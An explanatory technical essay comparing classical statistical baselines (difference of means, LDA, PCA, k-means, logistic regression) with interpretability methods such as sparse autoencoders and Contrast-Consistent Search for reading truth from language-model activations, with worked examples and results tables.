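# Classical Statistics as a Test of Interpretability Claims

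## Which classical methods serve as baselines, and what can they deflate?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its inner workings. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, consists of billions of numbers set by training, and no one can tell what the model has learned or how it reaches an answer just by reading them. Researchers have therefore developed methods for finding meaning in the numbers a network computes while it runs. Some of these methods are elaborate and need a lot of computing power, while others are ordinary statistical methods that are more than fifty years old and taught in a first course on data analysis.

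An older, simpler method serves as a baseline when researchers run it on the same task and data as a new one. If the new method scores higher, its added complexity has helped. If the two tie, the result gives no reason to prefer the more complex method and may also cast doubt on the explanation that came with it. Several prominent interpretability methods have tied with such baselines, so it matters which baseline a paper uses and what the comparison tests.

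### Activations, probes and AUC

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation and written h in the formulas below. In the smaller open models that most experiments use, h has a few thousand entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much interpretability work relies on the hope that a property of the text, such as whether a film review is favourable, corresponds to a direction in that space.

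A probe is a test for such a property. In the method described in *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a researcher runs a trained model on labelled inputs, stores the activations, and trains a much smaller classifier to predict the label from the activation h, without changing the original model. Most probes are linear. They consist of a direction w and give each input the score w·h, a weighted sum of the entries of h.

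The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes AUC as the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If two positives score 3 and 1 and two negatives score 2 and 0, the probe orders three of the four positive-negative pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold. A probe with an AUC of 0.2 is decent but points the wrong way, since reversing its direction w raises the AUC to 0.8.

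### Methods that need labels

The difference of means is the cheapest way to get a direction. Average the activations of the positive class, average those of the negative class, and subtract:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

Subtracting one class average from the other requires no training. If the data come in pairs that differ only in the property of interest, the subtraction also cancels whatever each pair has in common, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The formula does not account for how widely each class scatters around its average.

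Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which Ronald Fisher published in 1936, puts the scatter in:

w = Σ_W⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ_W is the within-class covariance, which describes how much each coordinate varies inside a class and how the coordinates vary together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions with more within-class spread. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) started from a difference of means between true and false statements, added a correction for interference from other features, and noted that the result coincides with LDA. If both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUC than LDA's.

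That guarantee assumes a known covariance. With several thousand dimensions and fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ_W has no inverse. The common remedy adds a constant λ to its diagonal, which gives w = (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where I is the identity matrix. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) vary λ to move between the difference of means and LDA. A very large λ outweighs the covariance and leaves the difference of means. As λ shrinks, the covariance correction grows, and at λ = 0 the formula gives LDA if Σ_W has an inverse. Papers usually use a value between these extremes and call the method shrinkage or regularised LDA.

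Logistic regression models the probability of the positive class as 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))). It chooses the direction w and offset b that make the observed labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty λ‖w‖² that keeps the weights small (L2 regularisation). For Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data, it finds the LDA direction. With few examples in many dimensions, the classes are often perfectly separable, and as the penalty vanishes the solution approaches the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Marks and Tegmark see a weakness when an unrelated feature varies along a direction that is not at right angles to the direction of truth. Logistic regression then tilts away from the unrelated feature, which helps it classify but moves it off the direction of truth.

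Ridge regression is the counterpart for a target y that is a quantity, such as the length of a text. It minimises

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

and has an exact solution. The penalty α matters more here than in textbook problems, because a regression with more coefficients than examples can fit its training data perfectly and predict nothing. Researchers therefore set α on data held out from the fit.

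### Methods that do without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the direction of unit length along which the data vary most:

maximise wᵀΣw subject to ‖w‖ = 1

where Σ is the covariance of all the data, with the classes pooled. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. Labels play no part, so PCA separates two classes only if the difference between them happens to be a large source of variation. Marks and Tegmark saw true and false statements fall apart neatly on the top two components of the activations of Llama 2 models, but they had built those datasets to vary in little else.

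K-means sorts unlabelled points into k groups. It looks for centres c₁ to c_k that minimise

Σᵢ minⱼ ‖hᵢ − cⱼ‖²

by alternating two steps: assign each point to its nearest centre, then move each centre to the average of its points. With k = 2 the groups amount to a classifier, except that nothing in the procedure determines which group is the positive one. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary in the same way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, use both methods as classifiers and settle the naming by checking which way round gives an accuracy above one half. That is one bit of label information, and it has a consequence for chance levels that comes up below.

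Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a point is, given a sample of ordinary ones with mean μ and covariance Σ:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Mahalanobis distance requires examples of ordinary cases but no labelled examples of unusual ones. If two coordinates each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, they tend to rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16 because the second point breaks this pattern.

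### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. PCA needs no labels, but in a space of m dimensions it returns at most m directions, all at right angles to each other. A language model may well represent more than m concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, as summarised in *Llama Scope* (2024), an activation is a combination of independent, interpretable features, which outnumber the dimensions but of which only a few are present at any time.

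A small example shows that this is possible. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) places three feature directions in a plane at angles of 120 degrees. If one feature is present with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½. Setting negative readings to zero makes all three values exactly right, although the plane has only two dimensions. This method fails when features are present together. If all three are equally present, their vectors cancel and the activation is the same as if none were present. PCA on such data can return at most two directions.

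The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most widely used attempt to undo superposition. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

z = ReLU(Uh + b),  ĥ = Dz + c

The function ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of z is a latent; its value is the latent's strength on this input, and the matching column of D is its direction. There are many more latents than dimensions, in some cases millions. Training needs activations and no labels. In the version that *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes, it minimises

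‖h − ĥ‖² + α‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the strengths. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and without it the exercise would be pointless: with more latents than dimensions, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) explains, the encoder could simply memorise its input. The constant α sets the price of each additional unit of strength. Later designs replace the penalty with other devices, such as keeping only the k largest strengths.

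The hope for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was that, if models store sparse features in superposition, the sparsest accurate reconstruction of an activation would use the model's own features. Researchers could then identify the concepts in play without guessing them first. Many latents did appear to respond to recognisable things. But Kantamneni and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth for the concepts a language model uses, so a dictionary that reconstructs activations well may still be the wrong one. SAEs can also take far more computation than a difference of means, which requires only two averages. Shi and colleagues report that one public suite of SAEs took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

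### One dataset, several linear baselines

Papers often report that a method beats "a simple linear baseline". How much this result means depends on which linear baseline was used, as a two-dimensional example can show. Two equally common Gaussian classes have means that differ by δ = (2, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. The second coordinate has the same distribution in both classes, so by itself it carries no information about the label.

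For any direction w, the scores of each class form a bell curve. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, collect the textbook results that turn this into an AUC. Define the signal-to-noise ratio as the distance between the class means along w, divided by the spread within a class along w:

SNR = w·δ / √(wᵀΣ_W w)

The score of a random positive minus that of a random negative is also Gaussian, with mean w·δ and twice the within-class variance. The AUC is the probability that this difference exceeds zero. It equals Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

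The difference of means points in the direction (1, 0). The class means lie 2 apart along it and the spread is 1, so the SNR is 2 and the AUC is Φ(1.41) = 0.92.

The LDA direction, Σ_W⁻¹δ, is proportional to (1, −0.8). The class means are still 2 apart along this direction, but the variance has dropped to 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, a standard deviation of 0.6. The SNR is 3.33 and the AUC is 0.99. All the gain comes from the second coordinate, which carries no information about the label by itself but is correlated with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate removes most of that noise.

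PCA uses the covariance of the pooled data, Σ_W + ¼δδᵀ. The separation between the classes adds 1 to the variance of the first coordinate, so the pooled matrix has variances 2 and 1 and covariance 0.8. Its largest eigenvalue is 2.44, with direction (0.87, 0.48). Along this direction, the class means are 1.75 apart and the within-class standard deviation is 1.30, because the top component is tilted toward the noise that the coordinates share. This gives an AUC of 0.83. The second component separates the classes better, although PCA ranks it lower because it has less variance.

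| Direction | w | Distance between means | Spread within class | SNR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top principal component | (0.87, 0.48) | 1.75 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| Second principal component | (0.48, −0.87) | 0.97 | 0.57 | 1.71 | 0.89 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| LDA | (1, −0.8) | 2.00 | 0.60 | 3.33 | 0.99 |

On these data, a new method with an AUC of 0.95 would comfortably beat the difference of means and the top component, but would still do worse than LDA, which dates from 1936. Two baselines described as PCA can also score very differently. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' five probing methods, "PCA regression", fits a logistic regression to the leading components. With both components and plenty of data, it would recover the LDA direction here and score 0.99, while a paper that used only the top component would report 0.83 for "PCA".

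Real activations show a similar spread. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, tried to distinguish factual from hallucinated answers using the activations of three models with seven to eight billion parameters, on three datasets. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset, the AUCs of four linear probes were 0.834 for the difference of means, 0.920 for shrinkage LDA, 0.928 for logistic regression without a penalty, and 0.952 for logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The table comparing the weakest and strongest probes labels the raw difference of means "Fisher", although it is not Fisher's discriminant, so a reader could mistake 0.834 for the LDA score.

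No single method is always best, either. Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained probes on trivia questions and tested them on other datasets. With the model Qwen2.5-3B, LDA was the best linear method on held-out trivia, scoring 0.696 against 0.652 for logistic regression and 0.541 for the difference of means. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, the difference of means scored 0.672 and the other two about 0.59. Grading may explain part of this change, since models ask for clarification far more often on PopQA and the grading counted those replies as wrong. Still, a researcher who chose a single linear baseline by its trivia score would have had a weaker one on PopQA.

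### What a baseline can test

The simplest claim a baseline can test is that a new method performs better. A fair test compares it with the strongest simple method that has access to the same information. An unsupervised method can reasonably lose to logistic regression, which is trained on labels, but if it also fails to beat PCA or k-means, which don't use labels, the claim is doubtful.

A method can also perform well for a reason other than the one its designers give. Testing their reason requires a baseline that lacks only the component they credit. For example, probes with hidden layers may beat linear probes because the property has a nonlinear shape in the activations or, as Lee and colleagues suggest, because the linear probe estimates the covariance poorly. In their data, shrinkage LDA closes about 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the best logistic regression, and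 a probe with a hidden layer stays within 0.002 of that regression. Bhandari and colleagues tested the covariance explanation with 280 to 600 training examples per dimension, enough to estimate the covariance well. Their nonlinear probes still beat LDA by 0.05 to 0.10 on the trivia questions, and shrinkage changed almost nothing, so poor estimation does not explain their gap.

The gap may not show that correctness itself has a nonlinear shape. Bhandari and colleagues appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the word was right. The word is right if it is "True" and the answer is correct, or if it is "False" and the answer is incorrect. If a model represented the word and the answer's correctness as two separate directions, a nonlinear probe could compute this combination but a linear probe could not. The nonlinear probe's advantage may therefore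 come partly from how the labels were constructed.

The third and most ambitious claim is that the model represents the property. Here the useful baseline is often the same probe applied to something other than the trained model. The input text already contains information about the label, and a network can pass it along without having learned anything about it. Belinkov reviews experiments with probes on randomised networks and reports that even random features hold a good deal of decodable information. The probe itself may also be doing the learning. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019 assigning random labels to words and training the probe again. A probe that does well on the random labels must be memorising them, so only the amount by which its score on the real labels exceeds its score on the random ones counts in favour of the model.

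A linear probe can score poorly on a feature that a nonlinear probe could recover. Shi and colleagues give the example of two rare features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare they are. A readout that takes the positive part for f₁ and the negative part for f₂ is right except when both features occur together, so it becomes nearly perfect as they grow rarer. A property that a linear or nonlinear probe can read may still play no role in what the model does next. Showing that it does requires changing the activation and observing the output.

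### Floors and ceilings

Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The score can only be judged against a comparison. One such comparison is a floor, the score of a baseline that has learned nothing about the property. The baseline can be random predictions or a probe trained on random vectors. *Probing with Noise* (2022) uses both, because a probe trained on noise can still learn that one class is more common than the other and use that to score better than random predictions. Farquhar and colleagues use a probe with random weights.

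A ceiling is the score of a comparison method that has information the tested method lacks. Farquhar and colleagues use logistic regression trained on the true labels as the ceiling for their unsupervised methods. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of probes for deception, trains "skyline" probes on part of each test dataset, and these reach an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. A probe trained on other data that scores 0.90 on one of those nine is therefore well below the ceiling, whereas the same score would be close to a ceiling of 0.91.

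In the Gaussian example, no method can exceed LDA's AUC of 0.99. The floor is the AUC of a random direction in the plane, which averages about 0.81 when the sign is chosen afterwards to put the AUC above 0.5, as with PCA and k-means. Slightly more than half of all directions beat the top principal component. With thousands of dimensions, a random direction usually captures much less of the difference between two classes, but how much less depends on the data, so researchers need to measure the floor in each experiment and cannot assume it is 0.5.

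## Does searching for logical consistency find truth better than PCA or LDA?

Training a probe for truth normally requires statements labeled by someone who knows which are true. Such labels are easy to get for statements about capital cities, but harder to get when a model answers questions that people can't check. If the labelers share a misconception, the probe may learn what people believe instead of what is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates a statement from its negation, since one must be true and the other false. They also ran PCA on the same activations, and it did almost as well. Much of the later research on CCS concerns why the two methods performed so similarly and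 whether they do so elsewhere.

### How CCS works

CCS starts from a set of yes-no questions and turns each into a contrast pair, two texts that differ only in the answer at the end. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺, "Are cats mammals? Yes", and x⁻, "Are cats mammals? No". Only one of the two is true, and nobody has to know which. Any task with two possible answers fits this format. For a film review, the endings are "positive" and "negative".

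The model reads both texts, and the researcher stores the activations φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻) at the last token. These differ because one text is true, but also, and probably much more, because one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove the effect of the word itself, CCS normalises the two sides separately:

φ̃(x⁺) = (φ(x⁺) − μ⁺) / σ⁺,  φ̃(x⁻) = (φ(x⁻) − μ⁻) / σ⁻

Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the per-coordinate mean and standard deviation of all the activations for texts ending in "Yes", and μ⁻ and σ⁻ are the corresponding values for texts ending in "No". Subtracting the means is essential, but dividing by the standard deviations matters less.

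A linear probe with direction θ and offset b then gives each text a probability p(x) of being true, by the same formula as logistic regression. Training chooses θ and b to minimise the average over all pairs of

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would satisfy it perfectly. The other term, the confidence loss, excludes that solution because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is near zero. A few cases show how the terms work together:

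| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

To classify an answer, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and predicts "yes" if the result exceeds 0.5. As with k-means and PCA, training doesn't determine which side of the threshold means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose the labeling that gave the higher accuracy on the test set.

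They expected this to find truth because the probabilities that a statement and its negation are true sum to one. They thought few other features in a language model would be consistent in this way. If so, a direction with a low loss would probably be the model's representation of what is true, even where its output is false.

### A lead of one point

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets covering the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, story endings and several kinds of question answering, with about nine prompt wordings for each. They used six models but left one, T0, out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. As a ceiling, they used logistic regression trained on the true labels. They also prompted each model for its answer directly (zero-shot prompting) and adjusted the threshold so that both answers were equally common.

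| Accuracy (%) | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| PCA on pair differences | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Bimodal salience search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression (labels) | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.0 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

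The PCA baseline subtracts the two normalised activations of each pair, c = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻), finds the top principal component of these differences, and answers according to the sign of each difference's projection onto that component. It has no consistency or confidence loss.

Commentators have often described the bimodal salience search as LDA, but it is a different method. It looks for the direction θ that minimises

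[var(θ·c | θ·c < 0) + var(θ·c | θ·c ≥ 0)] / var(θ·c)

This ratio is small when the scores form two tight clumps on either side of zero. Burns and colleagues likened the bimodal search to LDA because LDA also compares the spread within groups with the spread between them. But LDA takes its groups from labels, while the bimodal search forms them from the sign of the score, so the search is about as close to k-means as to LDA. The comparison does not include LDA, which would belong with logistic regression because both use labels. Logistic regression scored more than twelve points higher.

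As Farquhar and colleagues note, Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that the two simpler methods were 97% to 98% as accurate as CCS, which suggested that most of CCS's accuracy came from the contrast pairs. Those percentages are based on earlier scores of 69.2 for PCA and 69.8 for the bimodal search. The revised scores in the table are slightly closer to CCS. A ratio of accuracies overstates how close the simpler methods come to CCS, since guessing already gives 50%. CCS scores 4.0 points higher than zero-shot prompting and PCA scores 2.9 points higher, so using PCA on the contrast pairs achieves nearly three quarters of CCS's improvement.

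The remaining 1.1 points may be partly noise. Burns and colleagues estimate that the standard error of each average is at most about 0.8 points, and the significance tests they list compare CCS with zero-shot prompting, not with PCA. The gap also varies by model: PCA is 3.6 points ahead on RoBERTa, and CCS is more than 3 points ahead on T5 and UnifiedQA. On T0, which the average excludes, PCA scores 65.3, CCS 77.6 and the bimodal search 79.0.

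In the paper's test of misleading prompts, a series of absurd answers before the question lowered UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8. This suggested that CCS could recover what the model knew when its output was wrong. The bimodal search also rose, from 80.0 to 83.4, and PCA lost only about two points, so the robustness seems to come from reading activations instead of outputs, with little contribution from the new loss. It also isn't clear that the prefix made the model imitate falsehood, since a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect.

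The baseline for these scores is also higher than 50%. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested CCS probes with random, untrained weights, and they averaged about 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. Choosing the better of the two labellings afterwards helps, but the main reason is that true and false texts lie far apart in these activations, so many directions separate them. Roger then trained CCS repeatedly, requiring each new direction to be at right angles to all the previous ones, and accuracy fell only slightly over twenty rounds. On UnifiedQA, removing the original CCS direction reduced the next probe's accuracy from 92% to 91%, whereas removing the difference of means between true and false texts reduced it to about chance.

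One of the creators of CCS replied that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still cuts the error rate by a factor of five, and that twenty directions need not represent twenty different notions of truth. If the true and false texts form two well-separated clusters, boundaries at many different angles will divide them the same way. This is a fair answer to the charge that the model has many truth-like features. It also makes the success of CCS less surprising, because finding such an easy direction doesn't require a search based on the laws of probability.

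### Why PCA finds nearly the same direction

The near tie has an algebraic explanation, which Emmons published and which Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, credit to Nora Belrose and colleagues. For a direction w of unit length, let X be the score of the text ending in "Yes", w·φ̃(x⁺), and Y the score of the text ending in "No", w·φ̃(x⁻). PCA on the pair differences looks for the w that maximises the variance of X − Y:

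Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

Normalisation has already given X and Y a mean of zero, so the variances and the covariance are simply averages of products:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

The sum E[X²] + E[Y²] is large when scores lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2E[XY] is large when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A pair with scores of 1 and −1 contributes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to the total. A pair with scores of 1 and 1 contributes nothing, because the probe gives a statement and its negation the same truth score. Two scores of zero also contribute nothing.

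PCA therefore also searches for confidence and consistency when it is run on the differences within pairs. Farquhar and colleagues write that PCA ignores the consistency structure entirely, which is true of PCA in general but not of PCA on these differences. Because both methods used consistency, the tie shows that the particular loss in CCS added little on these data, not that consistency was useless.

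PCA and CCS weigh the two terms differently. In PCA, a direction's very high variance can make up for its poor consistency. In CCS, the logistic function keeps every probability between 0 and 1, which limits how much a few very large scores can contribute. This difference had little effect in the original experiments but has large effects in the later ones.

### Two theorems about the loss

Even if PCA and CCS find the same direction, it could still be the direction of truth. Farquhar and colleagues challenged the argument for that interpretation by proving that the CCS loss does not distinguish truth from any other two-valued property of the questions.

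Their first theorem applies to any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z. They define a probe by p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The two probabilities sum to 1, as the laws of probability require, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its answer to each question is h, which in this example is only whether the question contains a z.

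The second theorem applies to any probe, including an imperfect one with probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.3. Given any desired pattern of answers, a new probe can be built by replacing both p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) with one minus themselves wherever the original probe's answer disagrees with that pattern. In the example, they become 0.2 and 0.7. The pair's sum stays the same distance from 1, so the consistency loss does not change. The original confidence loss can change, because it measures closeness to 0 but not to 1, so Farquhar and colleagues made it symmetric. With the symmetric version, every probe has a counterpart that has the same loss and gives any chosen pattern of answers.

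The theorems prove that such probes exist as functions, so a low loss doesn't imply that a probe has found truth. They don't prove that a linear probe on a real model's activations can express these functions, or that training would find them. For example, no direction in the activations matches a random assignment of yes and no to a million questions. Which property CCS finds depends on what the model represents linearly and how strongly, which has to be determined by experiment.

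### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues compared CCS, PCA, k-means, an untrained random probe and logistic regression on three of the original datasets and three models, the largest being Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run. Burns and colleagues had trained CCS ten times and kept the run with the lowest loss, which hides how much the result depends on where training starts. On ordinary prompts with Chinchilla, PCA and k-means matched or beat CCS and varied less between seeds.

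The first experiment used prompts containing film reviews from the IMDb dataset, with "Banana" appended to a random half and "Shed" to the rest. Both texts in a contrast pair got the same word. On Chinchilla, the accuracy of all the unsupervised methods at classifying the reviews' sentiment fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means instead sorted the prompts by their last word, as did a substantial share of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. Other CCS probes did not, although the probes differed only in their starting values. Within each group of prompts sharing a last word, the activations still showed a smaller division by sentiment.

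A second experiment used a distraction that might occur in real text. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews and inserted her opinion, "Alice thinks it is positive" or "negative", at random. All the unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The paper acknowledges that the probe may only have registered whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, so the result does not prove that the model was tracking a character's beliefs.

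In a third experiment, Alice's view was only implicit. The prompt explained that she disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic when a text was about a company. Nearly half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla misclassified company texts, as Alice would, but got other topics right. PCA and k-means did better than CCS and mostly gave the correct topic.

The effects varied with the model and the data. On DBpedia, a dataset of topics, the correct answer remained the top principal component even with the random words, so PCA and k-means still did well. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words than the other models, and Alice's opinion had to appear several times before the probes predicted it. Across these cases, the methods find whichever property is most prominent in the pair differences, which is sometimes the correct answer.

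A feature's prominence can change without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally raised the accuracy of the unsupervised methods on Chinchilla, especially PCA and k-means. A researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

Farquhar and colleagues also counted how often CCS and PCA gave the same answer. If two methods are each 80% accurate and make their errors independently, they agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. By itself, this is only weak evidence that they find the same feature, since two quite different methods would also do so if both failed on the same difficult questions.

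### How a banana detector can have a low loss

In the online discussion of these experiments, a reader objected that CCS should never settle on a probe that outputs 1 for texts ending in "Banana" and 0 for texts ending in "Shed". Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so p(x⁺) = p(x⁻), and the consistency loss is 1, the worst possible value.

One of the paper's authors replied that the probes instead detect an exclusive or (XOR) of the last word and the label, which is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds. The first condition is that the text ends in "Banana", and the second is that its label is "negative". This gives p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for a banana question, and p(x⁺) = 0 and p(x⁻) = 1 for a shed question. This probe, which the first theorem describes, has zero loss in both cases, and its answer depends only on the word.

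A simple model of the activations shows why this defeats the normalisation. Let a be +1 for the text with the label "positive" and −1 for the one with "negative". Let s be +1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, and let b be +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". Consider what happens to different coordinates when the researcher centres each side and subtracts:

- A coordinate that contains only a is constant on each side, so centring removes it.
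- A coordinate that contains only s or only b is the same in both texts of a pair, so it cancels in the difference.
- A coordinate α·a·s, which records whether the label fits the review, leaves a difference of 2αs.
- A coordinate β·a·b, which combines the label with the random word, leaves a difference of 2βb.

Only the last two remain. With balanced data, their variances are 4α² and 4β², and PCA picks the one with the larger variance. CCS is supposed to find the coordinate a·s, which is itself a combination of the label with another property. A stricter normalisation that removed every such combination would therefore remove the truth coordinate as well as the banana one.

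All this requires the model to have a direction for a·b, a combination with no obvious use. The author said that plots left out of the paper showed such directions, and guessed that models keep them because they make later computations easier. The reader found this hard to believe as a general claim and ran experiments to refute it, but reported in January 2024 that the author had been right. The assumption is less strange for Alice's opinion, where the combination is whether two words in the prompt match.

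### Where PCA falls behind

In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem found a setting where CCS is not a roundabout way to do PCA, contrary to what the experiments so far suggest. They tested Llama 2 with seven billion parameters on nine datasets, training CCS with 30 seeds on each. They took activations from layer 16 at both the token that contains the answer and the full stop after it. The original experiments used only the answer token, because the prompt ended there.

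They first removed parts of the CCS loss. On the five datasets where CCS worked reliably, training with the confidence loss alone gave accuracies between 81% and 100%, at most six points below full CCS. Training with the consistency loss alone gave only 60% to 70%, so the term that expresses the logical constraint contributed little by itself. The confidence loss did more than prevent the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, because preventing that by other means did not restore the accuracy.

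Schouten and Bloem explain this by how much the activations vary along different directions. Along a direction where they hardly vary, all scores are near zero and all probabilities are near 0.5, so every pair is trivially consistent. The confidence loss pushes the probe toward directions with larger scores. On IMDb, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component. But high variance is a poor guide to truth if something else varies more. They think a direction should be judged by how consistent it is relative to its variance.

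For example, X and Y might each have variance 1 along direction A and always be exactly opposite, so E[XY] = −1 and Var(X − Y) = 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. Along direction B, each might have variance 10 with a correlation of +0.7, so E[XY] = 7 and Var(X − Y) = 10 + 10 − 14 = 6. PCA chooses B because Var(X − Y) is larger, even though a statement and its negation usually get the same verdict along B.

Schouten and Bloem offer two corrections. Both can be solved exactly as eigenvalue problems, so neither depends on a random start. The first subtracts the variance of the scores from the variance of their differences. In the decomposition above, this cancels the confidence terms and leaves only −2E[XY], which is 2 for direction A and −14 for direction B. The second divides the variance of the differences by the variance of the scores, which gives 4/2 = 2 for A and 6/20 = 0.3 for B. A scores higher on both.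 The ratio has the same form as the one LDA maximises, with pair differences in place of labelled classes.

The following table gives accuracies in per cent, with the median over seeds for CCS. "Contrast" is the version that subtracts.

| Dataset | CCS, answer | PCA, answer | CCS, full stop | PCA, full stop | Contrast, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
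| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| Spanish-English translation | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| IMDb reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 86 | 82 | 93 | 86 | 89 |
| SNLI | 86 | 77 | 85 | 81 | 87 |
| COPA | 55 | 54 | 47 | 49 | 48 |
| RTE | 50 | 49 | 57 | 58 | 58 |

At the answer token, PCA scores within a point of CCS on seven of the nine datasets. At the full stop, PCA falls to near chance on comparisons, cities and Amazon reviews, while CCS stays above 90%. On these three datasets, the first principal component captures something else, as it did with the sheds and bananas, but later components still contain the information. The second scores 97% on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth scores 94% on comparisons.

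This is the best evidence that searching for consistency can help find truth. It also limits what one can conclude from the original tie, because PCA matched CCS at the one token where the contrast between the answers dominates the activations. But the evidence doesn't favour the CCS loss over simpler mathematics, because the eigenvalue method recovers the lost accuracy without gradient descent. It also avoids the instability of CCS, whose accuracy on EntailmentBank at the full stop ranged from 48% to 94% depending on the seed. All of these results come from a single layer of one fairly small model.

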